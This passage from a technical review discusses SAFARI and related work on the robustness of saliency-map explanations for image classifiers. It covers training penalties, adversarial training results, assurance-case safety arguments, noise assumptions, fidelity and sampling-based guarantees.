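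The proof gives a reason to penalise the Hessian during training, but it doesn't show that robust classification and robust explanation are correlated, because two upper limits can fall together while the actual changes behave differently. A limit on the absolute change in a map also doesn't guarantee a high PCC, which ignores the map's overall size. If training shrinks the gradient but leaves K unchanged, the same absolute change can distort the map's pattern more.

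### What training achieved

Huang and colleagues tested two penalties, one on the size of the gradient and one on the size of the Hessian, separately and together. They also tested adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for perturbations that raise the network's loss and trains on the perturbed inputs. The table gives the highest J that a search found; a negative value means that no other label scored higher than the original.

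| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Worst J | F̂: worst PCC | F̂: ln P | F̃: worst PCC | F̃: ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.1% | 22.43 | 0.06 | −3.9 | 0.93 | −31.5 |
| MNIST, gradient penalty | 98.9% | 11.37 | 0.10 | −15.7 | 0.92 | −45.0 |
| MNIST, Hessian penalty | 98.9% | 10.59 | 0.17 | −21.3 | 0.90 | −43.9 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.9% | −0.16 | 0.21 | −28.7 | 0.59 | −89.1 |
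| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.8% | 42.58 | 0.02 | −18.6 | 0.85 | −71.5 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 87.6% | 42.34 | 0.01 | −21.8 | 0.85 | −65.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian penalty | 77.9% | 8.99 | 0.08 | −99.2 | 0.81 | −91.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.3% | −0.67 | 0.25 | −100 | 0.80 | −96.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 91.7% | 51.08 | 0.08 | −21.6 | 0.86 | −70.8 |
| CelebA, gradient penalty | 91.2% | 25.29 | 0.06 | −70.2 | 0.88 | −83.3 |
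| CelebA, Hessian penalty | 90.4% | 18.71 | 0.09 | −100 | 0.86 | −95.9 |
| CelebA, adversarial | 78.9% | −0.45 | 0.55 | −100 | 0.81 | −95.6 |

Adversarial training improved the worst case for F̂ most, raising the average PCC from 0.02 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.08 to 0.55 on CelebA. Only the CelebA figure is above the failure threshold of 0.4, so on CIFAR-10 a search could still typically find a misleading map. Adversarial training also lowered test accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 on CelebA.

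The Hessian penalty is more attractive if the concern is random noise rather than a deliberate attack. On CelebA it lowered ln P for F̂ to −100, the point at which the algorithm stops, and reduced accuracy by only 1.3 points, but it left the worst case almost unchanged, at a PCC of 0.09. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by 9.9 points.

Huang and colleagues say their results show a strong correlation between robust classification and robust explanation, but they calculate no correlation coefficient, and each dataset provides only five points, one for each training method. The pattern also has exceptions. On CelebA, the gradient penalty halved J but slightly lowered the worst-case PCC for F̂.

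For F̃, part of the connection follows from the definition. Every case of F̃ is an adversarial example, so F̃ can't be more probable than misclassification. Training that makes adversarial examples rarer must eventually make F̃ rarer too, whatever it does to the maps. The worst-case scores for F̃ after adversarial training are harder to interpret. J is negative on average, so many seeds had no adversarial example to compare, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles those seeds in the averages.

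### Larger datasets and newer training methods

Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes explanations more robust on small datasets, but they report that the advantage disappears on larger ones. Their evidence comes from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value and measured how many of the most important pixels stayed the same. With adversarial training, the overlap fell from 38 to 17 per cent for simple gradients and from 26 to 19 per cent for Integrated Gradients, but rose from 29 to 56 per cent for DeepLift.

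SAFARI's results on CelebA, whose images are only 64 by 64 pixels, may therefore not apply to ImageNet. The ImageNet test doesn't refute them, because it used random perturbations and didn't measure the worst case. It also used the strict measure that Kamath and colleagues criticise. Under their tolerant measure, adversarial training improved Integrated Gradients from 71 to 73 per cent.

More recent evidence suggests that image size alone isn't the problem. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested several training methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels. They searched for the largest change in the direction of each saliency map, measured from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). For simple gradients on a ResNet50, adversarial training reduced the average largest change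 from 0.61 to 0.21 without lowering accuracy. They used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation than SAFARI's, so the accuracy results aren't directly comparable.

Two other approaches did better on that network. An explicit gradient penalty reduced the change to 0.11 but took about four times as long to train. A learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable reduced it to 0.10 with almost no extra training time. The idea is that large steps prevent training from settling where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this also tends to reduce curvature with respect to the input. This supports the view in SAFARI that training can make explanations more stable by reducing curvature.

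No approach worked best in every setting. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, adversarial training reduced the change for simple gradients from 0.35 to 0.18, whereas the gradient penalty increased it to 0.57. For vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh parts of an image, methods that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise maps of the attention weights. SAFARI's experiments include only convolutional networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet to future work, so the disagreement over large datasets remains open.

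The results also show that optimising stability alone can make a model less accurate. Replacing the ResNet50's activation function after training reduced the change in its maps to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add a penalty to the training objective for differences between the GradCAM maps of an image and its adversarial version. Another term steers the map towards a reference region. On wildlife photographs from one camera site, accuracy under attack was 42.4 per cent, against 3.6 per cent with standard training. Accuracy was about the same without the reference region, at 42.8 per cent. The region did make the highlighted pixels matter more to the prediction, since removing them reduced the predicted probability by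 58 points on average, compared with 38 without it.

Chen and colleagues' only evidence that the maps stay stable under attack is heat maps of three example images. Testing for SAFARI's second type of failure, F̃, would be important here. The penalty on map changes discourages F̂, but it could encourage F̃ whenever an attack changes the label, because the network has learned to keep the map the same. At that camera site, the trained network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

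## What the scores can contribute to a safety argument

A saliency map affects safety when someone acts on it. Suppose a hospital lets a network sort scans and relies on radiologists to catch its errors by checking the saliency maps. F̂ (same label, different explanation) could lead a radiologist to overrule a correct decision, and F̃ (different label, same explanation) could hide a wrong one. A claim that this check makes the system safe needs evidence that such failures are rare enough.

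Engineers present this kind of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim such as "this system is acceptably safe" to the tests that support it. British regulations require one for nuclear energy. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain how to build one for a system that contains a neural network. Three of them later worked on SAFARI.

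### From a score to a claim

Their argument works downwards from the whole system. Experts list the ways in which it could depart from its intended operation and cause harm. A fault tree then traces each harm back to combinations of component failures, which lets engineers work out how often each component may fail. For a classifier, the quantity of interest is λ, the probability that it mislabels the next input. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

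λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i

where λ_i is the probability of a wrong label within cell i, and Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. The weights make a difference. In a demonstration with 62,500 cells, the plain average was 0.30 per cent, but weighting the cells by expected use raised it to 0.49 per cent.

SAFARI's probability score could replace λ_i, with the norm ball around each seed as a cell. The sum would then estimate how often the system produces a misleading explanation, provided the seeds represent the images it will process in use. Huang and colleagues don't make this estimate. They pick their seeds at random from standard datasets and weight them equally.

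SAFARI also does not check whether the network's labels and maps are correct. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust but unreliable, so they count errors against the true label. SAFARI instead compares against the network's own label and map for the seed. If the label is wrong and the map highlights the background, SAFARI records no failure as long as both stay the same. Using the true label would catch wrong labels, but there is usually no true map to compare with.

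SAFARI compares two maps, but the radiologist sees only one, and a changed map may still look plausible. The probability of F̂ or F̃ is therefore not the probability that a reviewer makes a mistake. Connecting the two would take an experiment with reviewers, which SAFARI doesn't include.

### Attacks and accidents

SAFARI's two scores support different claims, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide by SAFARI co-author Zhao (2025). Zhao links worst-case results to security, because an attacker looks for the worst input, and probabilities to safety, where the risk has to stay below an acceptable threshold but needn't be zero.

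The CelebA results show that a search can find failures that random noise would almost never cause. With standard training, the average ln P for F̃ was −70.8. For an image with that value, about one random perturbation in 10³¹ causes the failure. A camera taking 30 pictures a second for a century would take about 10¹¹, so uniform noise would almost certainly never cause it. Yet the genetic search found adversarial examples whose maps had an average correlation of 0.86 with the originals.

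A reviewer would also want to know how often the map stays the same when noise changes the label. Every case of F̃ involves a changed label, so this rate is the probability of F̃ divided by the probability of a changed label. Huang and colleagues report both probabilities but not the ratio. For the standard MNIST network, the average ln P is −24.28 for a changed label and −31.47 for F̃, which gives a typical ratio of about one in 1,300. So when random noise changes the label, the map nearly always changes too, and an attentive reviewer might notice. An attacker can remove that warning, since the search found adversarial examples whose maps had an average correlation of 0.93 with the originals.

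Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. Backup components, fail-safes and human oversight can stop a network's error from causing harm, and no test of the network alone can measure their effect. The right unit of risk also depends on the system. Engineers count failures per hour for flight control software, which runs continuously, and failures per demand for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, which acts only when needed. The perturbations, the radius and the definition of failure also have to come from how the system is actually used.

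In March 2025 Zhao described SAFARI as the only extension of probabilistic robustness to explanations so far. He also wrote that the field still needed end-to-end case studies that use such scores to support a claim about a complete system. Without such a study, SAFARI's scores can help compare designs but don't show that a particular system is safe enough.

The distinction between attacks and accidents also matters for training. Zhao proposed looking for the widest region of adversarial examples instead of training on the single worst perturbation, because wide regions contribute most to the probability of an error. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with this aim and tests it in experiments with 38 networks. The method reduced the probability of misclassification more than ordinary adversarial training did, with a smaller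 loss of generalisation. These results concern only labels. Fewer changed labels would limit F̃, but it is an open question whether the method also reduces F̂.

### Averages that hide fragile images

Dong and colleagues add up probabilities, whereas SAFARI's tables appear to average the logarithms of probabilities, which can hide a few fragile images. The published averages are therefore consistent with a wide range of values for Dong and colleagues' sum.

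Each seed's ln P lies between −100, where the algorithm stops, and 0, which means certain failure. For a given average ln P, the mean probability is lowest if all 100 seeds have the same value and highest if as many as possible are at 0. The table gives both limits for F̂.

| Network | Average ln P | Lowest possible mean probability | Highest possible mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | −18.63 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 81% |
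| CelebA, gradient penalty | −70.22 | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian penalty | −99.20 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

An average of −99.20 is strong evidence, because even the most fragile of the 100 seeds can't have a ln P above −20. An average of −70 is weaker evidence, because 29 of the seeds could fail every time. Such extremes are unlikely, but a safety argument shouldn't have to assume they don't occur. Publishing the value for each seed would remove the doubt. Another option is to report the mean probability among the worst few per cent of seeds. Zhao mentions this measure, conditional value-at-risk, as an alternative for classification.

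### Noise in tests and noise in use

All these probabilities also depend on the assumption that noise is uniform. Dong and colleagues make the same assumption within each cell but allow another distribution where there is evidence for it. Real disturbances can be far from uniform. Camera noise may be stronger in dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives these two examples and proposes a more cautious test. A small model is trained to generate the noise that causes the most errors within a given radius, instead of the noise being fixed in advance. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a radius of about 0.031, almost the same as SAFARI's. Uniform noise caused errors on 0.7 per cent of trials with images the network had classified correctly. The learned noise caused errors on 9.0 per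 cent when it could depend on both the image and its label, and on 13.5 per cent when it could depend only on the label.

A familiar type of noise can also cause more errors than uniform noise. In the 2026 conference slides for *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused errors on 16.4 per cent of trials, compared with 2.8 per cent for uniform noise at a radius of about 0.063. In a separate test on an adversarially trained network, learned noise caused errors on 4.4 per cent of trials, compared with 0.16 per cent for uniform noise. Some of SAFARI's best results also come from uniform noise after adversarial training, so they may be too optimistic for the same reason.

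Even with learned noise, someone still has to decide which distributions are realistic. If the model may choose any distribution, it can choose one that always produces the single worst perturbation, which makes the test a worst-case test. Training also doesn't always find the most damaging noise. Noise that can depend on the image should do at least as much harm as noise that can't, because it can ignore the image. In the experiment at the larger radius, however, image-dependent noise caused errors on only 15.8 per cent of trials, against 26.8 per cent for noise that ignored both image and label. The results for learned noise are more cautious than those for uniform noise, but they don't guarantee an upper limit on the error rate.

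The experiments cover classification, not explanations. Extending the method to F̂ would be difficult for LIME and SHAP because the method trains the noise model with gradients, which they don't readily provide.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, test explanations for tabular data with perturbed data points that resemble the observed data, so the test doesn't depend on inputs that would never occur. A version for images could use the lighting changes and transmission faults that occur with a particular camera.

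The radius needs similar justification. SAFARI bases it on the distance between classes, so the correct label is probably the same throughout the norm ball, but that distance doesn't indicate how large the disturbances will be in use. Dong and colleagues applied the same principle to CIFAR-10 and chose a radius of 0.1, more than three times SAFARI's 0.03.

### Stable but unfaithful explanations

Even with realistic noise, a poor score may be due to the network. Kiourti and colleagues compared well and badly trained networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and chest X-rays. They stopped training the bad ones after one or two passes through the data. On the X-rays, the well-trained network was 94.5 per cent accurate and the badly trained one 76.5 per cent.

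Rankings under the older sensitivity measure changed on these datasets too. Guided Backpropagation fell from third on the well-trained X-ray network to last on the badly trained one. On MNIST, SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, rose from second to first. Rankings under Kiourti and colleagues' measure again stayed the same.

An unstable saliency map can mislead radiologists whether the network or the explanation method is responsible, but the cause matters when engineers want to fix the problem. They might retrain the network, or they might only need to make LIME reuse its image segments.

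A more serious problem for a safety argument is that a stable map can be wrong. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, which tests whether a map identifies the pixels the network relies on. They replaced random sets of pixels with a neutral baseline, half the image at a time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and checked whether the total attribution of those pixels predicted the change in the network's score. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input were less stable but more faithful. A designer who chose a method by its F̂ score alone could therefore get a more stable but less faithful explanation.

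This is a warning but doesn't prove a general trade-off. The stability measure uses the raw distance between maps, so a method that produces small values can look stable for that reason alone. Removing half an image also gives the network an input unlike its training data, so its response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary images. Still, a safety argument that used SAFARI's scores would need separate evidence of fidelity.

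### Guarantees from simple sampling

Subset simulation can estimate very small probabilities, but its stated error depends on the random walks being long enough. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a firmer guarantee for a different property, called soft stability. The method keeps only the most important features of an input, such as the top quarter of the patches in an image, and hides the rest. It then reveals up to r more features at random and checks whether the network's prediction changes. The stability rate τ is the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

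In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". The test never recalculates the explanation, so it can't detect F̂. It checks whether the selected features are enough to support the decision, which is closer to fidelity. This may be why LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates on images in this test, although both did very badly on F̂ in SAFARI's tests.

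The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true rate if the number of samples N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, 738 samples are enough, whatever the network or explanation method. If no sample changes the prediction, a second formula limits how common failures can be:

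N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Jin and colleagues say that this certifies "hard" stability, which means that no addition within the limit changes the prediction. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that at most a share ε of the additions change it.

The same formulas would work for SAFARI's failures, because F̂ and F̃ are also yes-or-no outcomes. If 2,995 random perturbations of an image produced no misleading explanation, an engineer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would produce one. At SAFARI's reported speed for LIME on CelebA, this would take about 37 minutes per image. The claim would apply only to that image and the chosen noise, and a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion samples. But if the safety target is one in 1,000, simple sampling gives stronger evidence than an estimate of 10⁻³¹, which is too small to check by counting.

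Comparable tests exist for some explanations of language models. Jin and colleagues applied theirs to RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify tweets, and treated each word fragment as a feature. Their test separated the explanation methods less clearly than it did on images. SAFARI's definitions don't transfer directly, because words have no equivalent of a small change in pixel values. For text-to-image models, Zhao describes a test that alters characters in the prompt and compares the resulting sets of images. He lists finding suitable definitions for other generative systems as an open problem. For a tool that explains a language model's answer, a version of F̂ might use rewordings that leave the answer unchanged, but someone would first have to decide which rewordings preserve the meaning and how to measure the difference between two explanations.
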